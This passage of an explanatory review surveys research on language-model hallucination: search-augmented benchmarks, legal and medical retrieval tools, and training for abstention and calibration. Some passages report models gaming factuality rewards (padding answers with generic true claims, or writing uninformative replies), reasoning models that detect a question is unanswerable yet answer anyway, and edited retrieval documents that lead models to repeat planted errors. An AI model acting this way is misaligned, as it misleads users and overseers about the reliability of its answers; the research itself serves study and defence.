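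A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. At every turn in law, research and medicine, the model under test must give a source for its factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these three fields and sampled five claims from each response, up to 1,500 claims per field.

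An automated judge then looks up each cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, and partial support counts as no support. The hallucination rate here is the number of hallucinated claims divided by all the claims that the judge could extract and verify, which is very different from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate.

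The judge scores coding responses differently, because programmers seldom cite sources for a function call. It reads the whole response and fails it if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or calls a function with invented arguments. The coding rate is the share of responses that fail.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. Both came out in late 2025, so newer models may do better.

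| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average of the four | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

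Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but the effect varied widely by field. In research and medicine, Claude's rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Claude's in coding rose slightly, though chance could explain increases that small.

Fan and colleagues don't explain why search helped so little in law. One possible reason is that the legal check fails a citation if even the year, court or page number is wrong. Another is that much legal material is behind paywalls. Neither explains why Claude improved in law but GPT-5.2 did not.

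Without search, a model that must cite a source for its factual claims has to produce the citations from memory, which most users would never ask it to do. A true claim also counts as hallucinated if the cited paper doesn't support it, so Claude's 84% hallucination rate in research doesn't mean that 84% of what it wrote about science was false. Some of the improvement with search comes from better citations rather than better knowledge.

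To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the source existed as cited and 87.9% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. With this much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but the disagreement is too small to explain a fall from 84% to 30%. The students checked only research questions, so the judge's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain.

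### Invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues give an example of a citation that is correct in every detail but still misleading. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but SimpleQA's questions are supposed to have answers that don't change over time. A reader who only looked up the reference would miss the error, because the paper exists and its title and authors match.

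For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source was wrong and how often it failed to support the claim. These figures overlap because nearly every claim with a bad source is also counted as unsupported. Subtracting the rate of bad sources from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a genuine source but go beyond it or contradict it.

| Share of all research claims | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
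|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source nonexistent or wrongly described | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Source genuine, claim unsupported | ≈ 45% | ≈ 23% | ≈ 47% | ≈ 46% |
| All hallucinated claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad sources for both models, which accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement. The share of claims that misrepresented a genuine source stayed at about 46%.

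That comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, since a model that cites more genuine sources has more of them to misrepresent. Among claims that cited a genuine source, the share their sources didn't support fell with search from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Claude.

Some of the remaining errors have a technical cause. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that has read only an abstract or a search snippet can identify the right paper but has to guess at its details. Better tools for reading documents should reduce these errors.

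The choice of sources probably matters too. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference between the models. Encyclopedia articles are short, freely available and written in general terms, so they are easier to summarise correctly. If they are right, Claude's lower rate comes partly from citing easier material, and a specialist who wants the original research might not see the same advantage.

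### Later turns and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each reply takes the whole conversation as input. In research conversations, the share of incorrect first-turn references that came up again later ranged from about 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

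Repetition is probably only part of the cause. If Claude repeated just 10 of its 256 wrong references, most of its later errors must have been new. The follow-up questions may also be harder. The simulated user is told to ask specific questions about what has already come up, and these tend to lead to details that few documents cover. In coding, the trend went the other way, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the conversations starting with a broad request and narrowing to fixing one function. Asking the same question with and without the earlier conversation would separate the two causes.

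Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. Without search, it lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). The 18-point fall that The Decoder reported compares GPT-5 without reasoning to GPT-5.2 with it. With reasoning on in both models, the fall was 11 points.

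More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucinations further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. Both models cited more distinct sources as they reasoned longer, which gives readers more to check.

On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 also hallucinated less at the high reasoning setting without search than at the default medium setting with search, where it hallucinated 35.6% of claims. For this model and field, extra reasoning would have helped a developer more than a search tool. Fan and colleagues did not test high reasoning and search together, so it isn't clear whether the gains would combine.

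In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about things that were either obscure or made up, such as the elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. In art and research, where they could compare the two directly, the models usually declined to answer questions about made-up items but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure artwork leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A chatbot that decides for itself when to search could make the same mistake, answering from sparse training data when it should look the fact up.

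### Legal research tools sold as grounded

Lawyers could buy retrieval systems built for legal work well before general chatbots routinely searched the web, and some vendors advertised these systems as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to assess how well such products performed. Its results are out of date because they describe products from 2024, but the study remains an important test of the vendors' claim.

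Researchers tested legal AI tools on more than 200 open-ended questions, which they wrote by hand and preregistered (fixed publicly before the test) so they could not later drop questions that gave inconvenient results. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the work, reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave incorrect information on more than 17% of questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about a third. GPT-4, a general model without these tools' legal databases, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

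Lexis+ AI thus had about 60% fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4, and Westlaw's tool had roughly a quarter fewer. Both gains are worthwhile, but they are far smaller than a buyer would expect from the term "hallucination-free." A lawyer who asked the better tools six questions could expect about one answer to contain a hallucination.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because a commercial product also differs from plain GPT-4 in its prompts, its document collection and possibly its underlying model, any of which could raise or lower the error rate. Lexis and Westlaw both used retrieval over large, professionally maintained legal collections, yet their error rates differed twofold. Such design choices can therefore matter a lot, and whether a product uses retrieval is a poor guide to its reliability.

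LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the figures today because the vendors have changed their products. That caution is justified, but it doesn't supply a new error rate. HalluHard is the closest to an update because it reuses many of the same legal questions. Its results suggest law remains hard for models with search, since about a third of the legal claims from both late-2025 models were hallucinated. The two sets of percentages can't show a trend because Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted individual claims.

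### Medical guidelines

Medicine seems well suited to retrieval because doctors work from published guidelines that change over time, and a system can search the current version. The HalluHard results support this. Claude's hallucination rate on guideline questions fell from 85.6% to 29.2% with search.

Researchers have studied retrieval in medicine extensively, but the results are hard to combine into one estimate of how much it helps because the studies lack common datasets and measures. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, found 917 articles from November 2022 to May 2025 and reviewed 67 of them. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, did their review because the field lacked a systematic overview of the available datasets,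 retrieval methods and evaluation frameworks.

Some studies also make few direct comparisons between models with and without retrieval. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with retrieval on two German guidelines about blood vessels supplying the brain, but tested only one, GPT-4o-mini, without it. The results can show which model works best with the guidelines, but they can measure the benefit of retrieval only for GPT-4o-mini. A more capable model might gain less because it already knows more of the guidelines, or gain more because it reads them better.

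Comparing scores from different tests has the same problem, though it is less obvious. The full title of Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* adds that the benchmark "Shows Search Tools Help". In that benchmark, the FACTS suite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43 points higher with search than from memory. But the two parts of the suite ask different questions, and Google's researchers chose especially hard ones for the part answered from memory, so the gap reflects both the effect of search and the difference in difficulty.

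### When documents make answers worse

Giving a model documents can also lower its accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested how tampered documents affect retrieval systems. One model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents, but its accuracy was about six percentage points lower with genuine retrieved documents. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but when given documents that left out the answer, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

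The cause was an instruction to answer only from the documents. When the researchers supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained on all 147 questions, although it clearly knew many of the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the model without documents had to be given different instructions. The questions were also about well-known people and things, which made memory unusually useful. The model would have remembered little about obscure topics or a company's internal files.

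The model gave fewer correct answers because it abstained, which annoys users but is seldom dangerous. A developer could recover those answers by letting the model add information from its training, but the additions would be grounding errors. This would improve a trivia app but would be a fault in a tool that summarises contracts.

False documents are more dangerous than missing ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different sets of documents. One version left out the evidence, and another included a correct passage that Setiawan had edited to support a wrong answer, placed among other retrieved passages. The models reliably abstained when the evidence was missing. With the misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions, even though the prompt explicitly told them to abstain when appropriate.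 Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, which amounts to about a quarter of all questions in that version.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. Setiawan's explanation is that an instruction to abstain leads a model to check whether the documents contain enough to answer the question, and a false document does contain enough. Checking whether the document is correct would require another source or relevant knowledge. The three models have only 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones, which store more knowledge, may detect more of the planted errors. But the model in *In RAG We Trust?* had learned many of the answers and still didn't use that knowledge when told to rely on the documents, so knowledge alone may not be enough.

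Documents that almost answer the question can also lead to errors. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, many models given insufficient evidence responded with plausible details that were not in the documents. This seems to conflict with the reliable abstention in the other two studies, but differences in the documents may explain it. A passage on an unrelated subject gives a model no material for an answer, while a passage about the right company in the right year, as in the Green Fields example, supplies most of an answer and leaves one gap for the model to fill. Whether models abstain when they have documents depends on both what the documents contain and what the prompt allows.

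Some models in the same test made the opposite error and declined to answer even though the documents contained the answer. The rate of this error varied widely between models. A developer who tightens the instructions to prevent invented details may therefore get fewer correct answers.

Search results on the open web are often messy even when nobody has tampered with them. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest subset, leading models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, answered almost none correctly. Pham and colleagues looked for questions that such models fail, so this result is little evidence about ordinary searches, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. But on questions like these, a search tool offers much less protection against wrong answers than the high SimpleQA scores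 suggest.

Good documents don't guarantee a faithful answer either. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the supplied text, even when it is relevant. Their work comes from Vectara, which runs the summarisation leaderboard where GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4%. Finding several papers and citing each for a specific detail is much harder than summarising one supplied page, which helps explain why GPT-5.2's rate on research claims was near 50% even with search.

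### Which errors search leaves behind

Search is most useful for information the model doesn't have. HalluHard probably understates this benefit, because its research papers and medical guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have learned about them in training. When a guideline is published after the training data ends, search can supply it if the system finds the new version and ranks it above the old one.

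HalluHard also doesn't count errors that come from the sources themselves. Its judge checks whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the source is right, so a claim passes if the model faithfully repeats a false statement from a web page. The 30% rate for Claude with search may therefore miss some false claims, and it includes some true claims with poor citations, so the real share of false statements could be higher or lower.

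Search changes which errors a user is likely to meet. Without it, nearly half of Claude's hallucinated research claims involved a bad source, and many of these could have been caught by looking up the reference or running a simple program that checks whether citations exist. With search, Claude made far fewer hallucinated claims, but about three quarters of them cited a genuine source. For GPT-5.2, the share was nearly nine in ten. To catch these errors, a reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim, which takes much longer than checking that the link works.

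## Does training for factual answers and admitted uncertainty help?

Training can cut a small model's wrong answers to factual questions by more than half. Most of the reduction comes from the model declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong, rather than from knowing more. The published experiments mainly use models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how much these methods help the leading models. Some common kinds of training, including training for reasoning, make models less likely to admit that they can't answer.

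### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's September 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate", by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

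"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who picks the model with the best scores on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses. The paper argues that adding more hallucination tests won't change this while the main tests still reward guessing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

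p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because −pt appears on both sides. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average +0.2 points and should answer. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, and AA-Omniscience's one-point deduction corresponds to t = 0.5.

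A model can't reliably match its caution to a test's penalty for wrong answers if the test doesn't state that penalty. If the test states a confidence threshold, one model could in principle do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above it. Kalai and colleagues want these thresholds stated in mainstream benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, as well as in specialised hallucination tests.

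The derivation shows what a test rewards, but not how strongly real models respond to that incentive. It also assumes that a model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right. Researchers can check both points with reinforcement learning by changing the reward and keeping everything else the same.

### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for training two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The TruthRL reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

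The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several replies to the same question. GRPO then compares each reply's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average replies more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-level reward scores them all the same, so training favors neither. With the three-level reward, an abstention scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

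| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four tests | Right ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 62% |
| No documents, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 63% |
| No documents, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 40% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 59% |
| With documents, two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 48% |
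| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 30% |

This is good evidence for the argument about guessing. The two-level reward almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, the three-level reward cut the model's wrong answers by about 60% and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. With documents, the three-level reward also raised accuracy, presumably because the model learned to use them better. Qwen lost more accuracy without documents. Its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

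Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0, answering beats abstaining when the model is more than 50% confident, and raising the reward to 0.5 moves that threshold to 75%. On CRAG with documents, this lowered Llama's wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also lowered its right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The researchers preferred the reward of 0 because it gave the best result on their main score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer and adds one for each right answer. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the more cautious version scores +3.1 and the other −1.6. The best training reward therefore depends on how serious errors are where the model will be used.

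An older approach, R-Tuning, relabels the training data instead. In their version, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if none of the samples was right, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Without documents, Qwen made about as few errors as with TruthRL (11.3%), but it answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly, roughly half as many.

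Excessive caution remains a concern with reinforcement learning too. *KARL* (2026) criticises methods such as TruthRL for still declining too many questions and losing accuracy. Other successors, including *TIAR* (2026) and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), adjust the training to the difficulty of each question. The latter trains agents that search for information, and rewards them much more for declining questions they rarely get right than for declining questions they usually get right. It also adds a penalty to stop them from declining everything.

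Training can also get stuck when all the replies in a group are abstentions, because they have the same reward and GRPO can't reinforce one over another. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this collapse when training penalises errors.

### Making long answers more factual

In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly tried to improve long answers by fine-tuning models on preferred examples. An automatic checker scored the factuality of several answers the model had written to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead used pairs of answers, making the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

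*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared these older methods with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 7,000 synthetic prompts and VeriScore, the claim-level test, as the checker. The figures below are averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Training | Supported claims ÷ all claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
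|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, with a reward for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The same, with a reward for relevance instead | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the best factuality figures gave the answers the judge liked least, so a developer who looked only at the share of supported claims would have chosen the wrong one. The high-scoring version had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

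Adding a reward for relevance fixed most of this problem. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and the model still made more supported claims than before. But almost a third of its claims remained unsupported. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final score, although with different models, and no human checked the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that score well on VeriScore without being more accurate.

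Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a larger model checked each complete answer against passages from these pages. The answer earned 1 point if the checker found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" also earned 1 point, since it contradicts nothing. Only the checker had access to the pages, so the trained model still answered from memory.

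On biographies, the share of Qwen3 8B's claims that were incorrect fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. DPO lowered the share of incorrect claims only to 66.9% in this experiment.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a graded reward based on VeriScore. It reduced incorrect claims in biographies nearly as much, to 51.7%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward lowered that score only to 53.9.

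This reward also has a loophole. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model avoided errors by writing very short, uninformative answers. The researchers stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the model kept its other skills.

Training can help more when answers can be checked against a complete source. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about users from compressed records of their behaviour. Its reward model compared each answer with the full original record and penalised fabrication, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. On 1,000 test questions, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. Human graders found a similar trend. This is a narrow task, though, and most questions about the world have no equivalent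 record.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user or another program to decide what to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer.

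A wrong answer with 90% confidence therefore earns −0.81, while one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². The model thus maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence.

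Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information to justify a confident answer. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct.

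| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR almost eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy on the kind of questions used in training, with little loss of accuracy. The reward was the main cause, since prompting a model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty narrowed its HotpotQA gap by just 3 points, from 37 to 34.

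A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users choose which answers to trust. For RLCR on HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A program that rejected low-confidence answers would still accept many wrong answers and reject some right ones.

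Later papers point to weaknesses in the reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, notes that right and wrong answers both get zero reward when the model states zero confidence. This may make training less stable, so the paper proposes a reward in which every right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that a model learns only from the confidence levels it states in training. If it nearly always says 95%, it has few chances to learn that 60% would get a higher reward.

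*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards coverage, the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its errors within a set limit. With this reward, removing the Brier term did little harm and sometimes helped. Coverage is closer to what a user needs because it measures how many answers remain after unreliable ones are removed.

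### Rewards from a model's internal activity

Checking every claim with a web search is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to check claims more cheaply. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes text. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers as supported or hallucinated, and the probes then learned to predict these labels.

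When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The paper's main result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but only when the probes keep running while the model answers. The trained model alone produced only 10% fewer. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves. Connecting the probes to the original model, without the new training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the 58% reduction requires no reinforcement learning.

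The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10% improvement does not come from saying less. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, apart from a two-point fall on the knowledge test MMLU. However, Gemini graded the training data and the final answers, so any consistent mistakes in its labels would affect both.

### Training that makes hallucination worse

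Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know can make it hallucinate more, even when those facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the training examples contained new facts. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many it learned. A likely reason is that such examples teach a model to assert things its own knowledge doesn't support.

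*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) helps to explain these earlier results. It reports that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies they saw to unfamiliar questions in training, and that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. The first finding explains why R-Tuning produces so many abstentions, because a model trained to answer every unfamiliar question with "I don't know" will imitate that reply.

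Wei and colleagues' results fit this account. When they fine-tuned Llama on the correct CRAG answers without documents, its wrong answers across the four tests rose from 53.1% to 75.2% of all questions. About two thirds of the increase came from questions it had declined to answer before, and the rest from questions it had got right. When they included documents, which often contained the facts the model lacked, wrong answers rose much less, from 54.1% to 58.9%, and right answers increased. A company that wants a model to use its internal manuals therefore has reason to prefer retrieval to fine-tuning on their contents.

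Training for reasoning can cause a different problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some rest on false premises, and others leave out necessary information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail can count as abstaining.

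Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. They often made up information missing from the question, and they sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers.

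Both reasoning models in that comparison learned from written examples of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which tested the Tülu 3 models saved after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and following checkable instructions. The judge in these tests agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

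Other results are similar. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' tests of long answers, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B had lower shares of supported claims than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 10 and 13 percentage points respectively. In Damani and colleagues' study, training only for correctness also widened the calibration gap on unfamiliar tests from 40 to 46 points.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem is not inevitable. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini is a reasoning model, yet it abstained far more often on SimpleQA than its predecessor, o4-mini. TruthRL's three-level reward is one way to produce such a change.

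Training on human preferences has less consistent effects. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its influence on hallucination as still debated. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 8B for overall quality as rated by another model, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The rating model gave more weight to detail than to accuracy, and human raters who don't check facts could easily do the same.

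### More knowledge or more abstention?

Chen, Asai and colleagues separated the two by giving Qwen3 8B two kinds of test. In one it could say "I don't know", and in the other it had to give its best guess. PopQA contains short factual questions, many of them obscure, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Figures marked "≈" are calculated from the others they report.

| Share of all questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when forced to guess |
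|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | ≈ 20% | 71.2% | ≈ 8% | 20.2% |
| PopQA, after training | ≈ 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA, before training | ≈ 49% | 50.0% | ≈ 1% | 48.2% |
| GPQA, after training | ≈ 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

Accuracy under forced guessing barely moved, so the model knew about as much as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from abstention. (The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.)

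The model was much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. On PopQA it attempted about half as many questions as before. If it had picked them at random, it would have answered about 10% of all questions correctly, but it answered 18% correctly. Even so, about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone asking it obscure questions would get fewer false answers than before but still couldn't trust the answers it gave.

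Wei and colleagues' tests without documents show the same pattern, with many fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model is a partial exception because it made more supported claims per answer. This improvement doesn't require new knowledge either, since a model can learn to state more of what it already knows.

### Subjects outside the training data

The ability to abstain carries over to other question sets, at least in part. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG, but when it answered without documents, its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, and from 53.9% to 18.9% on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. R-Tuning transferred much worse.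 The model declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems, most of which it had been able to solve.

A model's stated confidence is less reliable on new subjects. RLCR's calibration gap was 3 points on HotpotQA but 21 points on the six other tests. The 21-point gap is still half the base model's, but a developer who set a confidence threshold using familiar questions could get far more errors than expected on unfamiliar ones. The threshold needs testing on the questions users will ask.

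Most of these transfer tests use questions with a short, known answer. AbstentionBench covers faulty or incomplete questions, and a model that has learned to decline obscure trivia won't necessarily notice when a question omits a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight. Testing TruthRL- and RLCR-trained models on AbstentionBench would show whether they have learned to recognise missing information or only the limits of their memory.

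## Do prompts, longer reasoning and self-checking help?

Developers and users can also try to reduce hallucinations without retraining the model, by changing its instructions or using more computation for each answer. Telling a model not to answer when it is unsure can prevent many wrong answers, but it also prevents some right ones. Letting a model reason before it answers often helps it recall facts, but making it reason for longer seldom adds much. In tests on small models, self-criticism and debate have done little or no better than asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

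The table shows how each method works and how much computation it uses. The counts for Self-Refine, best-of-N and debate are for the versions tested in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026).

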